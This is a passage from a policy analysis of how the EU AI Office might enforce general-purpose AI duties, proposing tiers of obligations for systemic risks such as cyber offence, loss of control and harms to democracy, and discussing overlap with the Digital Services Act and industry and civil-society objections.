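| Freedom of expression, democratic processes, concentration of power and non-human welfare | Research and a written explanation | Whether the company considered the evidence and answered objections |

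The specified risks would keep their existing duties. Cyber offence and CBRN weapons belong mainly in the first group, while harmful manipulation and loss of control need both tests before release and monitoring afterwards. A narrower harm could have a stricter duty than the broad category it falls under. For example, false voting dates would belong in the first group even though "democratic processes" is in the third.

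The current Code instead requires the same basic steps for every risk that a company identifies as systemic, though it gives companies more freedom over acceptance criteria for risks other than the four mandatory ones. The AI Office could use the matching now to decide what evidence to request first. Making it binding would require changes to the Code, and Article 55 would still apply to every systemic risk.

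For the second group, the AI Office could work with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the research organisation interface, whose paper Uuk summarises, sees that law as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to elections and minors, while the AI Act covers model-level duties. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. This would help with ChatGPT but not with a companion app that has two million users, because the Digital Services Act's threshold is 45 million.

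Industry could object most strongly to the third group. EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be clear enough for a company to foresee what would break them. A company's duty to explain its effect on democracy may fail that test if an official can always say the explanation wasn't good enough. The AI Office could reduce this problem by seeking fines only when a company gives no explanation, makes false statements or ignores evidence it already has. Writing the explanation would still cost the company something and might not prevent any harm, but a short, honest one shouldn't cost a leading developer much.

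Civil society groups could object that the lightest duty would apply to some of the largest possible harms. Companies would also have a reason to keep such harms unmeasured, because a good indicator might move a harm into a group with stricter duties. The AI Office could reduce that incentive by deciding itself when to move a harm and by having outside researchers with access to company data develop the indicators.

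If a harm is difficult to reverse, such as a few companies gaining lasting control over political information, a reliable indicator might come too late to be useful. Legislators concerned about this could restrict specific conduct, for example by banning companies from secretly promoting candidates through their chatbots. Investigators could check the system prompt and chat records for a breach without first estimating the harm to democracy.
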